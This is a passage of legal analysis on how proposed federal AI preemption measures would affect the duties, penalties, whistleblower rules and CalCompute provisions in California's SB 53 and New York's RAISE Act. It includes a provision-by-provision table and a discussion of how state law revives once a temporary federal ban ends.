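A ban on enforcement alone would leave the duties in place without usable penalties. It would hardly raise a severability question, because the penalty clauses would stay on the books. If a court did ask whether the legislatures would have wanted duties without penalties, they evidently would have, because both acts already impose duties on smaller frontier developers that the penalty clauses don't cover.

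#### Only CalCompute and the whistleblower rules stay

If federal law displaced every duty that SB 53 places on developers, CalCompute and the whistleblower rules would still pass California's severability test. CalCompute is in the Government Code and the whistleblower rules are in the Labor Code, separate from the disclosure duties. The bill's history is good evidence on the volitional test, because the state Senate passed SB 53 as a bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute before Senator Wiener added the framework and reporting duties in the Assembly.

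CalCompute would remain unfunded, so the whistleblower rules would be the only part of SB 53 with any effect. They would protect an employee who warned of a catastrophic danger, but there would be few or no violations of SB 53 left to report. An employee who reported a violation of the FRONTIER Act to the government would have to rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, which covers violations of federal statutes.

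The RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules or computing cluster. Without its disclosure and reporting duties, it would consist mainly of the company registry, the fees that pay for DIGIT, and the office's rulemaking power. *Viviani* suggests that a New York court would let the office continue with fewer functions, though the court might doubt that the legislature wanted to charge developers for an office with nothing to oversee. The fee would adjust to some extent, because large developers pay a share of the programme's actual costs.

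#### The ban on local rules

Section 5(f) of SB 53 stops California's cities and counties from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It imposes no duty on developers, so none of the federal texts would preempt it. If the rest of the act were preempted, San Francisco still could not adopt its own rules, even a safety standard that the FRONTIER Act left states free to adopt. A city could fairly argue that section 5(f) should be invalidated along with the duties it was meant to protect, because the Legislature probably wouldn't have blocked local rules if it had known its own would be preempted. The severability clause weighs against this argument, but the Legislature could settle the matter by repealing the subsection.

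### What each federal text would do to each provision

The table brings together the results for the two acts as they stand, on these assumptions:

- Congress enacted each text in the form described here, and both states took the broadband money that triggered the Senate pause.
- A court judged each provision separately.
- Trahan's floor keeps the three subjects in the July bill and compares each state duty with its federal counterpart.

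"Displaced" includes duties that remain in the statute but that the state cannot enforce. In the FRONTIER Act column, "open on 'new'" means that the ban covers the duty but the word "new" may exempt it.

| Provision | House moratorium | Senate compromise | FRONTIER Act, July text | Floor version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Likely displaced: documentation | Likely displaced: documentation | Open on "new" | Open: depends on federal rules not yet written |
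| Publish changes within 30 days | Likely displaced: documentation | Likely displaced: documentation | Open on "new" | Untouched: stricter than the federal duty |
| Follow the framework | Likely displaced: can block a release | Likely displaced: can block a release | Untouched: probably not disclosure | Untouched: probably not disclosure |
| Basic transparency report | Likely displaced: tied to a model's release | Open: contents look clerical | Untouched: mostly not about catastrophic risk | Untouched: mostly not about catastrophic risk |
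| Risk summaries in that report | Likely displaced: documentation | Likely displaced: documentation | Open on "new" | Open: close to the federal duty |
| Internal-use risk summaries | Open: confidential | Open: confidential | Open on "new" | Open: close to the federal duty |
| Incident reports, SB 53 | Open: confidential | Open: confidential | Open on "new" | Likely displaced: slower and narrower |
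| Incident reports, RAISE Act | Open: confidential | Open: confidential | Open on "new" | Open: same deadline, fewer incidents |
| Ban on false safety statements | Open: may not regulate models | Open: resembles ordinary deception law | Open: may only restate existing law | Untouched: broader than the federal ban |
| Attorney-general penalty suits | Displaced for every covered duty | Displaced for every covered duty | Open: follows the duty | Open: follows the duty |
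| New York's filing and fee | Likely displaced: a condition of working on models | Likely displaced: a condition of working on models | Untouched: not risk information | Untouched: not risk information |
| DIGIT's power to add duties | Likely displaced: no way to enforce them | Likely displaced: no way to enforce them | Likely displaced: added duties would be new | Open: stronger duties stand |
| California's whistleblower rules | Untouched: employment law | Untouched: employment law | Untouched: cover employees, not developers' disclosures | Untouched: no federal counterpart |
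| CalCompute | Untouched: binds only the state | Untouched: binds only the state | Untouched: binds only the state | Untouched: binds only the state |
| State portals and annual reports | Untouched: bind only the state | Untouched: bind only the state | Untouched: bind only the state | Untouched: bind only the state |

A court would almost certainly decide the six cells marked "open on 'new'" together, because they all depend on the meaning of "new". The open cells in the two moratorium columns are less closely linked, because a court could find that requiring a confidential incident report does not regulate a model but that requiring a summary of internal-use risk does.

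The floor column is the least certain, because Trahan had published only an outline. According to the Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, her new version would also expand incident reporting. If so, the RAISE Act's reporting duty would look weaker by comparison and be more likely to be preempted.

Outcomes under the floor would also vary by company, because some developers that must have a framework under California law would not need one under federal law. Under SB 53's clause on "applications," a court could suspend the state duty for companies that have an equivalent federal duty and leave it in force for the others.

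### When a temporary ban ends

A federal ban does not repeal a state statute, so the state law generally takes effect again without a new vote once Congress lifts the ban. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Tua v. Carriere* (1886). A federal bankruptcy act had displaced Louisiana's insolvency law, and the Court held that the state did not have to re-enact its law after Congress repealed the federal act in 1878.

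*In re Rahrer* (1891) applied the same rule to Kansas's ban on alcohol. In 1890 the Supreme Court decided that states could not stop people from selling imported liquor in its original packaging. Congress quickly passed a law subjecting such liquor to state control, and Kansas arrested a seller under its existing statute. The Court held that Kansas did not have to pass the statute again.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act would both take effect again if federal preemption ended. Section 5(e) of SB 53 makes the act inapplicable only "to the extent" that federal law preempts it, so the act would apply again once the preemption ended. The RAISE Act needs no special wording to revive.

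The June draft of the Great American AI Act is a slightly harder case, because it would bar states from keeping their laws "in effect" as well as from enforcing them. California could treat those words as ordinary preemption and leave SB 53 on the books. If Congress meant to order the state to repeal its act, the order would conflict with *Murphy v. NCAA*. A state that repealed its law, or replaced it as Colorado did in 2026, would have to legislate again to restore the old one.

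The bans in the June draft and the FRONTIER Act cover adopting laws as well as enforcing them. A court might therefore decide that a law passed during the ban was never valid and could not take effect when the ban ended, so a state would be safer passing it again afterward.

Neither state act phases its requirements back in after preemption ends. If Congress enacted the June draft on 1 March 2027, its bar would end on 1 March 2030, and California would require a large developer to have a framework covering all ten subjects at once. In New York, a company whose disclosure statement had lapsed would need a new one before continuing to work with a frontier model there. The federal duties on transparency and audits would expire at about the same time, so companies that had written frameworks for the federal rules could adapt them to the state requirements.

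Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) notes that Congress could renew both the bar and those federal duties. The Internet Tax Freedom Act also began as a temporary ban, a three-year moratorium in 1998, and Congress extended it repeatedly before making it permanent in 2016. Companies that had built their compliance around a single federal regime would have good reason to lobby for renewal.

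Under a floor, some state duties could also revive even if the federal law had no expiry date. The FRONTIER Act's July text lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the spending threshold for large developers through a regulation that takes effect at least 180 days after it is final. Suppose Trahan's version keeps that power, and the Under Secretary raises the threshold from $1 billion to $2 billion in AI spending over 36 months. A developer with annual revenue of $600 million that had spent $1.5 billion would no longer owe a federal framework, and California's duty would apply to it again.
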